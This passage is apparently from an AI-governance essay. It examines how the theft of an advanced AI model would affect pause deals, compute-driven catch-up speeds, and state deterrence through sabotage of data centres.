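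A thief could sign the deal and secretly keep working on a copy of the stolen model. With 1% of the victim's research compute, the thief would move at a tenth of the victim's old speed under the square-root rule, making 0.5 baseline months of progress per month instead of 5. During a complete pause, the thief would still make up 10 baseline months in 20 months. Plan A's slowdown is safer against a secret project than a complete stop, because the open projects keep improving.

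The deal could also collapse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 while the deal held back software. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast, so 100 times as much would make it roughly ten times as fast. If both sides then resumed racing, a thief could close a gap in 12 days that would once have taken four months. Plan A's answer is to build the new data centres so that other countries can destroy them if the deal fails.

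A badly designed pause can be worse than none. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that such a pause could use up a country's lead and its political support for pausing without making AI safer. The paper still says a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing. That seems less likely after a theft, when the victim has little lead to waste.

A theft might make the victim more willing to accept a deal, because the victim could no longer count on winning, but it could also make the thief less interested. Marsh argues that China's strongest reason to want a deal is that it expects to lose the race, and a stolen automated researcher would improve its chances. A deal on the scale of Plan A is unlikely in any case. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that its authors give such a deal a 3% to 15% chance, compared with 25% to 50% for a race in which nobody slows down.

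### If the victim speeds up or its government fights back

A theft could make a victim cancel a pause it would otherwise have taken. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain faces pressure to do this and carries on with development. Anthropic's current policy allows the same response, because it commits the company to delay only while it has a lead. The victim could also move chips from customers to research, which would make its research faster than it was before the theft.

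The victim's government could try to slow the thief instead. Kokotajlo describes options ranging from strict export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes. If sabotage cut the thief's speed from 2.5 to 1.25, a victim with a lead of 10 baseline months could pause for eight months instead of four. Marsh doubts this is a good way to gain time. It would probably gain much less time than a deal, and could lead to war. Even preparing for sabotage might prompt China to protect its data centres better or to attack first.

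*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought the threat could deter states from making the attempt.

The threat of attack could slow both the thief and the victim, but it would put the most pressure on the project that looked closest to dominance, which would usually be the victim's. A thief running a stolen model in secret might look much less dangerous than it was. If fear of attack held the victim to speed 2 while the thief continued at 2.5, the thief would close a gap of 10 baseline months in 20 months.

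Critics doubt that states could see one another's progress clearly enough for this kind of deterrence to work, or that sabotage would cause more than a short delay. Both objections are stronger when the target is a thief that has spread its work over many sites. The victim's data centres are larger and easier to find, so an exchange of attacks could well slow the victim more than the thief. That would matter less during a pause, when the victim's research had already stopped, but the attacks could leave the victim without the chips it needed to restart.
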